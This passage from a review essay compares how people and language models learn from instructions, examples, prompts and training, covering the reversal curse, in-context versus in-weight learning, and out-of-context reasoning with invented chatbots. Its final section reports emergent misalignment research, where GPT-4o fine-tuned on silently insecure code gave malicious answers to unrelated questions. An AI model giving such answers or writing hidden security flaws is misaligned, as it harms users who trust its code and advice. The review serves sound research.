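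Two features of the design make the results hard to compare with human learning. Adding planted replies puts more text between the instruction and the final question, so some of the decline may come from that distance rather than from the examples. The examples also look like previous answers from the assistant that the user accepted without complaint. After 43 such answers in French, it is plausible that the user wants French. Hermes-4 gave this justification when the researchers let it reason before answering.

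In another case, Hermes-4 wrote that the instruction required "USA" and that it should correct the earlier mistakes, then answered "EU". This resembles goal neglect in people, but it is a single example that the researchers picked out, and reasoning usually helped. In the fixed-answer tests, reasoning raised Hermes-4 from 2% to 68% and GPT-5.2 from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to 64%.

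Camassa and Shiller also told six models that the earlier replies had been planted. Five then followed the instruction more often, with the largest gain in Gemma-3 12B, from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, and the average change was not significant. The new wording also reminded the models to follow the original instruction, so a model could have improved without discounting the planted replies.

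### One sentence against an instruction

An instruction can lose its effect after a single sentence. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the new word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

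Next they put one sentence between the instruction and the test, without saying what it was for.

| Sentence in between | Preference for "letter" |
|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost unchanged |
| An ordinary sentence about a letter | Weaker, but still there |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reversed |
| A sentence in which somebody mails a mouse | Reversed |

Goworek and Dubossarsky attribute the pattern to what each sentence implies about the words' meanings. A sentence that uses "letter" for the animal agrees with the instruction, and one that uses "mouse" for the animal is evidence against it.

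The results may have a simpler explanation, because in every row the model ended up preferring whichever of the two words it had just read. Repetition alone can't explain this, since the same sentences had little effect without the instruction, and an ordinary sentence about a letter weakened the preference for "letter" instead of strengthening it. But the instruction may have made both words likely candidates, and the sentence may then have made the more recent one more likely. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their data do not rule out this kind of priming. The instruction was also about how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model would produce, and a model could reasonably treat these as different things.

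Differences between the tasks may explain why these models seem to do the opposite of the people who stuck to false advice for hundreds of trials. The people were choosing for rewards and saw the results of their choices, while the prompts contained no rewards or losses. Both experiments with models also put the instruction before the contrary evidence. They can't show whether an instruction changes how a model interprets later evidence, or whether the model would have followed an instruction that came last.

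### Did people evolve to follow instructions?

Language models seem to need special training to follow instructions reliably, but people do not obviously receive any. The 2025 position paper *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* proposes that evolution gave people a built-in bias to interpret and carry out instructions in language. According to the paper, this bias lets people perform a new task at the first attempt, much as instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and suitable responses) lets a model do so without examples.

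The finding that instruction vectors work better after post-training gives the idea some support, since predicting text alone did not produce them at full strength. But the accuracies in the same study are evidence against it. The base OLMo model followed simple instructions almost as well as the post-trained one. Post-training helped more in other families, raising accuracy from 77% to 85% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 58% to 77% in an older Llama model. Internet text contains many instructions followed by suitable responses, and a learner with no bias towards obedience can apparently learn a good deal from them. Children also hear many instructions, and adults respond when children comply.

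The analogy also compares two different kinds of process, because instruction tuning changes a model through examples of instructions and responses, which is closer to how a child learns at home and at school than to natural selection. Kanzi, the bonobo that carried out new spoken requests, also counts against the hypothesis, because his ancestors had no language to adapt to. A defender could answer that Kanzi grew up among people and never approached an adult human's ability, and that evolution may have strengthened in humans an ability that other apes have in a weaker form.

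Evidence from adults who already follow instructions well cannot distinguish an inherited bias from a learned one. Comparing children who have similar language skills but have received very different amounts of direct instruction would be more informative. If their ability to perform a new task from words alone depended mainly on the amount of instruction, it would look more like a product of training. If it hardly varied with instruction, that would strengthen the case for an inherited bias.

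## The same information in the prompt and in the weights

Davidson and colleagues compared instructions with examples, but both were in the prompt. Other researchers keep the text the same and change where it goes, either into the prompt or into the training data. The two comparisons are independent, as the rule about buildings shows:

| | In the prompt | In the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The user writes "left for buildings" before the question | Training documents contain the sentence "left for buildings" |
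| Examples | The user writes "house: left, church: left, tree: right" before the question | Training documents contain the same labelled words |

The most common error in comparing brains with language models is to confuse the distinction between instructions and examples with the distinction between the prompt and the weights. People can follow an instruction at once but form habits slowly, and a model can use a prompt at once but learns slowly in training, so the prompt looks like instruction and training looks like practice. But a researcher who compares an instruction in the prompt with examples in the training data has changed both the form of the information and where it is supplied, and can't tell which change made the difference.

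### Fast and slow learning in one network

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, proposed that in-context learning corresponds to fast, rule-based learning in people, and in-weight learning to slow, incremental learning. They had made much the same argument in a 2024 preprint, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*. Their networks learned from examples in both modes, so their comparison is between the two cells in the bottom row of the table.

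The research started from a puzzle about how the order of examples affects people's learning. When a single feature defines a category, people learn better if all the examples of one category come before the examples of the other (an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations). When the category depends on two features together, people learn better from shuffled examples (an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations). The interaction between the order and the kind of category was only just significant, at p = 0.04.

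A second human experiment used coloured animals, each with a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determined the column and the animal determined the row, or the other way round. By trial and error, participants learned the places of nine of the 25 combinations, which covered one full column and one full row. They then had to place the other 16. For example, someone who knows that the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator in row 2 can work out that the blue alligator belongs in column 3, row 2. Forty-seven of the 58 people who studied the column and the row as separate blocks could do this, compared with 36 of the 60 who studied the same nine animals in random order.

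Russin and colleagues first trained small transformers on one such grid in the ordinary way, starting from random weights. The networks learned the nine examples well when they came in random order. When the examples came in blocks, training on the second block overwrote what the networks had learned from the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The networks could not place the 16 new animals in either case.

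Other networks first went through meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that the network gets better at learning new ones. They were trained on 12,000 grids, each with its own arrangement of colours and animals and nine examples in the prompt. Because the right answers changed from grid to grid, the networks could not store them in their weights and could reduce their errors only by using the examples in the prompt. This slow learning in the weights produced networks that could learn a new grid without any change to their weights. They placed almost all the new animals correctly when the examples were blocked, but did worse when the examples were shuffled.

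The researchers then let these networks keep adjusting their weights while they learned a new task, so that both modes were active. The weights change less when the prompt has already worked well, because the correction shrinks as the right answer becomes more probable. For example, if the prompt doesn't help and the right answer has a probability of only 0.2, the correction to its score is 0.8. That is 16 times the correction of 0.05 that remains when the examples in the prompt have raised the probability to 0.95.

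This explains how one network can show both effects of order. On ordinary grids, learning from the prompt worked, the weights hardly changed, and the network learned better from blocked examples. On a grid rotated by 45 degrees, where a change in either colour or animal altered both coordinates, learning from the prompt failed and the errors changed the weights. The network then learned better from shuffled examples because they avoided catastrophic forgetting. Nobody had tested people on the rotated grid, so this result is also a prediction about people.

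The same mechanism produces a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples in the prompt, to imitate a heavier load on working memory. The more they blocked, the worse the network generalized and the more errors it made, but the better it remembered the answers once the examples were gone. Similarly, people under a heavier memory load take longer to learn simple associations between pictures and actions but remember them better later, and a brain signal linked to prediction errors stays strong for longer.

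The match with the human effects of order is less impressive because the researchers used only blocked examples and only simple rules in meta-learning, and their own checks confirmed that the training data determined whether blocking helped. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 provide better evidence because they had no special training for the task. Both placed new animals better after blocked examples and did badly on rotated grids. But the researchers tested these models only with prompts, so the results don't show how the two modes interact. The trade-off with retention depends less on the choice of training data, but we should expect it in any system that learns from its errors and has another way of avoiding them.

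Russin and colleagues match in-context learning to the explicit, verbal system in COVIS and in-weight learning to the procedural one. Their network has no separate module for either, so it shows how one network can produce the dissociations that led psychologists to propose two systems. The study doesn't show how instruction differs from experience, because nobody told the networks or the people the rule.

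### Rules or similarity to stored cases

An earlier experiment found almost the opposite pairing. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested whether transformers classify a new item by a rule or by its similarity to earlier items. One of their prompts gave these labels:

- a red triangle is "hib"
- a red square is "hib"
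- a blue square is "fep"

The simplest rule that fits the examples is that red things are "hib" and blue things are "fep", so a learner that uses the rule labels a blue triangle "fep". A learner that goes by similarity should choose each label about half the time, because the blue triangle shares its colour with the blue square, a "fep", and its shape with the red triangle, a "hib". It has nothing in common with the red square.

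Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an abstract version of this problem, with lists of numbers in place of colours and shapes. When the networks had learned the labels in their weights, they followed the rule every time. When the labels were only in the prompt, they split their answers evenly, as a learner that uses similarity would. The networks therefore used rules when the information was in the weights and comparison with examples when it was in the prompt, whereas Russin and colleagues associate rules with the prompt.

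The two results are compatible if the way a model uses its prompt depends on what it was trained to do. Chan and colleagues had first trained their networks to use the prompt on tasks that could be solved equally well by a rule or by similarity. When they used tasks that required a rule instead, the networks followed rules in the prompt too. A language model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary text, was partly rule-based in context, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. The researchers suggest that natural language favors the use of rules, but that only larger models learn this. They could not test how the pretrained models generalized from their weights, because that required control over the training data.

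There is therefore no fixed link between the prompt and rules. Anyone comparing language models with the brain has to specify which model they mean and how it learned to use its prompts.

### A fact that works in only one direction

The best-known difference between the two columns of the table concerns facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each that all kept the name and description in the same order. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

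| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. After training on statements that began with the name, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. But when a statement of the form "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can easily infer that B is A.

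Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the description more probable after the name. The sentence never requires the model to produce the name from the description, so the correction doesn't train it to store the fact in a form that would allow this. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, but the researchers knew of no human effect as extreme as this one.

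Their third experiment especially helps keep the rows and columns apart because it put instructions into the weights. They trained Llama models on sentences that told them which answer to give to a particular question, along with worked examples for most of the questions, then tested them on the questions that had no examples. If the instruction had mentioned the question first ("Answer this question with that answer"), the models got more than 80% right. If it had mentioned the answer first ("Answer with that when you see this question"), they got less than 7% right. A person would respond the same way to either instruction. Instructions in the training data therefore had the same weakness as statements of fact.

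The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved reversal. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training helps only if the model has to predict the missing name itself. Even in models that succeeded, the forward and reverse versions of a fact seemed to be stored separately, so such training may not give the model a single fact it can use in both directions.

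### The same documents in context and in training

In the experiment with invented composers, the model never had all the facts in its prompt at once. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a more even comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt, then asked the same multiple-choice questions. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model made more mistakes with long prompts.

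On questions about the invented celebrities from the reversal experiment, the model was nearly perfect with the documents in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning on them. Guessing among the four names would have given 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question.

The syllogism test had 69 examples, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp, and the right answer was "All troff are yomp". Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone sometimes lead to the right conclusion. Putting the examples in the prompt worked much better.

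The prompt had a smaller advantage in other tests. It helped the model reverse nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but less than it had helped with the celebrities. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model also got much worse at using the information in the prompt. In a larger body of connected facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

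To fix this, Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and to work out what followed from the documents taken together, then added these inferences to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and on many of the other tests it did better. The added text contained only what the documents already implied, so the original failure was not due to missing information.

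Fine-tuning is sometimes better than in-context learning, though. In the same study, results were more mixed for *process knowledge*, the ability to apply a procedure. The model had to transform mathematical expressions according to unfamiliar rules. In-context learning was better with few examples, but fine-tuning kept improving with more. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages, where a grammar generates strings of symbols. Fine-tuning was better for most models when the test strings came from the same language as the examples. In-context learning has the clearest advantage when a question requires the model to use a fact in a way that training did not.

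### What the hippocampus might add

In the late 1920s, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett studied rats that explored a maze without any reward. Later studies found that rats that had passed food when they weren't hungry went straight to it once they were. The rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) argues that the reversal curse is a failure of this ability. On this view, training stores information in a form suited to the task at hand, so the model can't use it later for a sufficiently different task.

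They think the hippocampus may offer a solution. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus quickly records particular episodes, while the cortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. A person who can recall an old episode can reason about it afresh, much as a model can reason about a document in its prompt. Some studies found that damage to the hippocampal region impairs latent learning, but others found that at least some forms of it survive.

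One of their tests separates stating a rule from using it. They trained small transformers on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's definitions, and others used it to encode a message. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definitions but never in an encoded message. After training, the networks could recite the definitions of these symbols and could apply them when the prompt included them. Otherwise, they almost always failed to encode the symbols. This gap between declarative and procedural knowledge appeared in a very simple system and was due to how the network stored the rule.

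Networks failed to reverse facts even when reversals were common in training. The researchers trained networks on 20,000 facts and on the reversed versions of 19,800 of them. The networks still failed on the reversed versions of the other 200.

The researchers then added a memory that put relevant training documents back into the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones. This nearly eliminated the failures on codebooks and reversals. It also helped agents find maze objects that they had passed but never had to look for, although their performance remained far from perfect. The networks had to learn to use the memory. If no training document contained a fact together with its reversal, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%, even with the memory.

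This is good evidence that the networks had the information but failed to use it from their weights. It is weaker evidence about the hippocampus, because the researchers made sure that the retrieved documents always included a relevant one. Finding the right memory is often the hard part for people, and the experiment left it out. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they point out that adding inferences during training, as in the earlier remedy, avoids the problem of finding the right memory, but only if somebody can guess in advance which questions will matter.

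### Recognizing a task or working it out

Even with its weights fixed, a model can use a prompt in two ways. It can recognize a task from training, or it can work out a new one. Suppose a model has learned about two equally common dice, one that lands on six 50% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. It now sees 20 rolls of a new die, with six sixes. If it assumes that the die must be one of the two it knows, the odds in favour of the first are

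(0.5 / 0.1)⁶ × (0.5 / 0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 4.2 to 1

It should then give the next six a probability of about 42%, whereas a model that just counts would give 30%. With 100 rolls and 30 sixes, counting still gives 30%, but the recognizer becomes more confident and less accurate. It gives 50%, because the evidence now overwhelmingly favours the first die over the second.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports separate circuits for these two methods in a two-layer transformer. The researchers trained the network on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depended only on the one before, according to one of a fixed number of probability tables. In the circuit for new tables, an attention head finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what came next. In the circuit for memorized tables, the network averages information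 about all neighbouring pairs into a single vector that identifies the table, which later parts of the network use to look up the answer. When the researchers inserted the vector from a sequence that followed table B into one that followed table A, the network predicted from table B.

The variety of the training data determines which circuit develops. With fewer than about 94 tables, the network memorized them. With more, it learned the general method, but if there were fewer than an estimated 7,000, it eventually went back to memorizing if training continued. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit the network learns faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorization by telling the network which table was in use, it rose about tenfold.

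Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, went further and reported a double dissociation. They trained small transformers on three common tasks and many rare ones, and computed a task vector (similar to a function vector) for each common task by averaging the network's internal activity. They then subtracted either the directions of these vectors or a second set of directions at right angles to them. The table shows how much of the prompt's benefit was lost, averaged over the middle layers.

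| Kind of task | Task-vector directions: common tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Other directions: common tasks | Other directions: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbol sequences | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

A figure above 100% means the network predicted worse than it would have with no benefit from the prompt. Subtracting random directions instead removed no more than 3% of this benefit on the new tasks.

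This is the lesion-style evidence that the comparison of instruction and demonstration heads lacked. Some of the pattern comes from the method, because they looked for the second set of directions only outside those the common tasks rely on. But they found the second set using the rare training tasks and tested it on tasks the network had never seen, so its large effect on those tasks was not guaranteed.

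The causal evidence comes only from small networks. Yan and colleagues saw a similar arrangement of familiar and unusual word tasks in most of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, but did not intervene in those models. The two studies disagree somewhat about why variety matters. Gibson and colleagues link the upper threshold to how many tables the network can represent, while Yan and colleagues found that the amount of data per task mattered more than the size of the network.

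In both studies the network always worked from examples in its prompt, so the results don't show that one circuit handles being told a rule and the other handles discovering it. An instruction might use either circuit. "Map a country to its capital city" could work mainly by recognition, since the task is common on the internet, while the model would have to build a rule about invented symbols from the words that state it. Researchers could test this by giving a model instructions for both kinds of task and subtracting each set of directions in turn. If the effect depended on whether the task was familiar, and was the same for instructions and examples, the important division inside the model would be between familiar and new tasks.

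## Training on a rule's text or on worked examples

Researchers can also train a model on either a rule's text or examples of the rule. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, for instance that Pangolin answers in German, without showing it any replies. They then gave it questions to answer as each chatbot. This tested out-of-context reasoning, the ability to use facts from training that the prompt does not contain. When the training data just repeated one sentence about each chatbot, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the figure rose to 17%. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Adding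 descriptions of three other chatbots, together with examples of their replies, helped further, but only when the training data also included the paraphrases.

### The text of a function and its results

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, built a training method around such pairs of descriptions and examples. Their main tests used short, randomly generated Python functions with nonsense names. One of them, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign:

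Blaankle(x) = |x + x|

The Blaankle of −7 is therefore 14. No model could know this in advance, and all of them scored zero before training.

The training data can contain the function's code, as the reply to a request for it, or an execution, which is a question about a particular input with its answer. The model learns both by predicting the next token, so there are two losses for training to reduce:

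declarative loss = −log P(code of Blaankle | request for the code)

execution loss = −log P(14 | question asking for the Blaankle of −7)

If the answer includes intermediate steps, the execution loss covers those too. The declarative loss involves neither −7 nor 14. A model could give the code a probability close to 1, which makes the declarative loss nearly zero, and still give the answer 14 a probability of only 2%, which makes the execution loss about 3.9. Reducing the declarative loss reduces the execution loss only if the model has some way of getting from the code to the answer.

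### Two curricula

In the first stage of the *proactive* curriculum, the model trains with both losses on other functions, using the code and 30 executions of each. In the second stage, it trains with only the declarative loss on Blaankle and the other test functions. The researchers then ask it for the Blaankle of −7.

The *retroactive* curriculum reverses the order. The model first reads the code of all the functions, including Blaankle, and then practises executing the others. The researchers mostly used reinforcement learning for this practice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

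Training on Blaankle's code alone gave the models little or no ability to execute it. With the full proactive curriculum, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, got 37% of the answers right on average. This was less reliable than having the code in the prompt. The models did better when they wrote out the intermediate steps, but got some answers right without them.

The model may have done poorly after training on code alone because it never learned that a function's code determines the answers to questions about it. Training only on code may also weaken a model's habit of answering questions. In experiments with Llama models, the researchers mixed 1,000 ordinary maths problems into the second stage to preserve this habit, and found that doing so was crucial.

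The retroactive curriculum, in which the executions of other functions come later, also worked, especially with reinforcement learning. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same executions, the model memorized them before it began to generalize. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even a single mixed stage approached the proactive result if each piece of code appeared often enough. Cook and colleagues suggest that a mixed stage is less efficient because the model reads some of the code before it has learned how code relates to answers. So the model seems to need paired examples at some point in training, and the order mainly affects how much training it needs.

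Practising on more functions helped, and so did using a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama that practised on 100 functions did about as well on unpractised functions as a 1-billion-parameter Llama that practised on 800.

The wording of the training data also mattered. The researchers had to vary the requests that came before the code, much as Berglund and colleagues had needed paraphrases. Code also worked better than an equivalent English description, such as "double the input and take the absolute value", though the gap was smaller in larger models. Documents about values are usually written in ordinary language, so this is a reason for caution about training models on them.

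The method also worked outside code, in a test where the training data defined invented grammars in symbols and the models had to write sentences that obeyed them. Models trained with only one of the two stages did about as well as stringing words together at random would. Models trained with both wrote valid sentences far more often, without any intermediate steps.

### One text against a hundred examples

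After the first stage, Cook and colleagues trained models on either a new function's code or executions of it. Training on one piece of code, shown five times, worked at least as well as training on up to 100 executions.

The comparison leaves out the executions needed for the first stage, as the researchers acknowledge. If that stage used 100 functions with 30 executions each, it would need 3,000 executions. If the method then saved 100 executions per new function, it would take 30 new functions to make up for the first stage. A model that learns Blaankle from executions may not need the first stage, because it practises the same task it is tested on. Even Qwen3-14B averaged only 37% after reading the code, so 100 executions probably did not teach these functions very well either.

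Code has another advantage, however many examples the model sees. Suppose a model sees only that the Blaankle of 3 is 6 and the Blaankle of 8 is 16. Both examples fit doubling, so the model has no reason to answer 14 rather than −14 when the input is −7. More examples with positive inputs would not help, but the code specifies the output for negative inputs too.

Cook and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with three ciphers they made by modifying well-known ones. Each cipher has a setting called the shift, which affects how far letters move along the alphabet. Online examples of such ciphers often use a shift of 13, so the researchers made training examples with a similar imbalance. After training on these examples, GPT-4o was more accurate with the shifts that were common in them than with other shifts. Another copy first practised executing code for ordinary programming problems and then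 trained on the ciphers' code, and its accuracy depended much less on the shift.

Training on the code and the skewed examples together worked best. According to Cook and colleagues, the code corrected the bias in the examples, while the examples helped the model carry out the procedure. This is plausible, but the combined training also gave the model more material than either kind alone. A useful comparison would replace the code with an equal amount of extra examples with the same skew.

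Other researchers combine text and examples by using the text to produce the examples. In *SkillCore* (2026), a model works through a task with a written guide in its prompt. The researchers then delete the guide and fine-tune on the actions that followed it. A guide can help the model complete more tasks at the first step. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B succeeded at 1,213 of 1,920 simulated household tasks with a guide and at 773 without one. Fine-tuning then worked better with the guide removed than with it left in, and the difference was significant in every setting except one form of training on a shopping task. In these methods, the model learns a general procedure from examples produced with somebody else's instructions, and its weights may never have to store the instructions as text.

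### Combining two functions

Suppose a second invented function subtracts 5. Applying Blaankle to −7 and then subtracting 5 gives 9, but subtracting 5 first gives −12, and applying Blaankle to that gives 24. A model that has learned the two functions from separate texts has to recall both and apply them in the right order.

Cook and colleagues found that models could do this to some extent if they wrote out their steps. Without doing so, GPT-4o had some success, while the smaller models failed. Low accuracy on such combinations does not by itself show that a model is bad at combining. If it gets each function right 37% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get only about 14% of the combinations right, even if it never makes a mistake in combining them. Berglund and colleagues saw a similar drop when a model had to connect two facts from different documents, such as which company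 made Pangolin and which language Pangolin speaks, with the best model scoring 9%.

### Stating a rule without executing it

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model can produce a correct algorithm, even as working code, but cannot carry it out. The gap also appears when the rule is in the prompt, so training is not its only source. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt also told it to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy collapsed as the sequences got longer.

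A model can therefore fail to execute a trained rule for at least two reasons. Suppose it gets 80% of answers right with the code in the prompt and 40% after training on the code. The 20% it misses with the code in the prompt reflects difficulty with the procedure itself. Only the further 40 points it loses after training come from having the rule in the weights instead of the prompt.

Pairing does not always work. In the codebook experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, small transformers had plenty of paired examples but could rarely use symbols they had seen only in definitions. The results probably differ in part because Cook and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had already seen a great deal of code.

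Another possible explanation is that a model that writes out its steps can begin by reciting Blaankle's code. This puts the rule in the model's context, where it is easier to use. The recited code would serve the same purpose as the memory that Lampinen and colleagues added to their networks. Recitation can't explain all the results, because the models also executed some functions and followed grammars without writing any steps.

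To test how much recitation matters, a researcher could train a model only on Blaankle's code, without paired examples, and then ask it to write out the code before applying it to −7. If it did nearly as well as with the code in the prompt, paired examples would mainly teach models to recall a rule at the right moment. If it still failed, they would also teach models something about executing the rule.

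### From behaviour back to a description

In the experiments described so far, a model read a description of a behaviour and had to produce that behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, asked whether a model can also infer the description from the behaviour. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn on a dry day may infer that a sprinkler has been on.

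Researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of these behaviours. They then filled a prompt with replies in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

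GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. But it did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini did not reliably identify any of the three. This test therefore provides evidence for abduction only in GPT-4o, and only for Pangolin.

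A second experiment tested whether earlier descriptions help a model learn from later examples. The researchers fine-tuned models in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with vowels rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. After four rounds, about half the words used by GPT-4o models already trained on the descriptions began with vowels. Models without that training needed all seven rounds to reach that level. In GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

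A weakness of the comparison is that the second group had received no earlier fine-tuning. Imran and colleagues report that training on the descriptions also made replies shorter, and they don't know how this affected the results. A better control group would have been trained on descriptions of other chatbots.

Berglund and colleagues had used a control of this kind in an earlier experiment with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a LLaMA model with up to 1 point for a positive film review and an extra 10 points for writing it in German. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and their average reward reached about 9.2. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the bonus, and their average reward stayed below 1. This is stronger evidence that a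 description can change what a model learns from later rewards, though the model was given Pangolin's name and did not have to infer it.

It is less clear that GPT-4o learned the vowel style faster because it inferred that it was Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, before the descriptions had made much difference to its style. How often it did so then mostly fell, and from the sixth round on it was lower than before the examples began. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions.

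Training on words that begin with vowels could also have made the name "Axolotl" more likely just because it begins with one. The model did not become more likely to call itself Albatross, which counts against this explanation. The vowel style is also unlikely to explain the name's later decline, since every word in "I am Axolotl" begins with a vowel. The model's descriptions of its own behaviour declined too, but that may be partly because explaining the vowel rule takes many words that begin with consonants.

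By the end, the model followed the rule fairly well but seldom named the chatbot the rule belonged to. The models that could recite a description without acting on it showed roughly the opposite pattern. Because the two results come from different models and different tests, they suggest a double dissociation between stating a rule and following it but don't establish one. A stronger experiment would train some copies of a single model on Blaankle's code and others on executions of it, then test every copy on both reciting and executing the function.

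### Declarative and procedural knowledge

In the psychologist John Anderson's theory, people compile declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge by practising it. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) uses this theory to argue that language models cannot reliably learn procedures from text, because text gives them no practice. Cook and colleagues' results count against the strong form of this argument, because their models executed Blaankle after only reading its code. But the models had practised executing other functions, so practice still mattered, and the skill carried over to a function they had never practised.

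The volunteers in the button-pressing experiment by Fregni and colleagues converted stated rules into action without training in following instructions, but they were adults with many years of experience in connecting what people say to what they should do. It is therefore fairer to compare them with a model that has already been through the first stage. On this view, models' need for paired examples supports the parallel between people and models.

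The parallel is weaker in another respect. Pretrained models already follow instructions in a prompt fairly well, but they lack the ability to act on a rule they read during training if the prompt does not repeat it. A person who hears a rule in the morning can usually recall it in the afternoon and follow it. If this depends on memory for particular episodes, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest, a language model's weights resemble only one part of the human system, and we can learn little from a model's failure to execute Blaankle about a person who can remember being told what it does.

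The failure also differs from goal neglect, in which a patient understands an instruction but doesn't follow it, though they may be able to at other times. A model trained only on Blaankle's code may never have formed a connection between the code and the answer. Researchers could tell the two apart by examining the model's internal activity. If they could recover the right answer from that activity, and a small intervention made the model give it, the problem would be closer to neglect.

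None of these experiments shows whether a model stores a function differently when trained on its code than when trained on its executions. Accuracy could be equal in either case. A researcher could make two copies of a model after the first stage and teach Blaankle to one through its code and to the other through executions. Because both copies start from the same weights, the researcher may be able to move activity from one to the other while they answer the same question. If the copy trained on code could use activity from the copy trained on executions, the two kinds of training would have produced at least partly the same procedure.

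## Narrow examples that change a model's conduct broadly

Models trained on facts or code often generalize too little. They fail to reverse a fact, or they recite a function they can't execute. Models can also generalize far too much from examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. They first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

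### Training on insecure code

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the request nor the reply mentioned the flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

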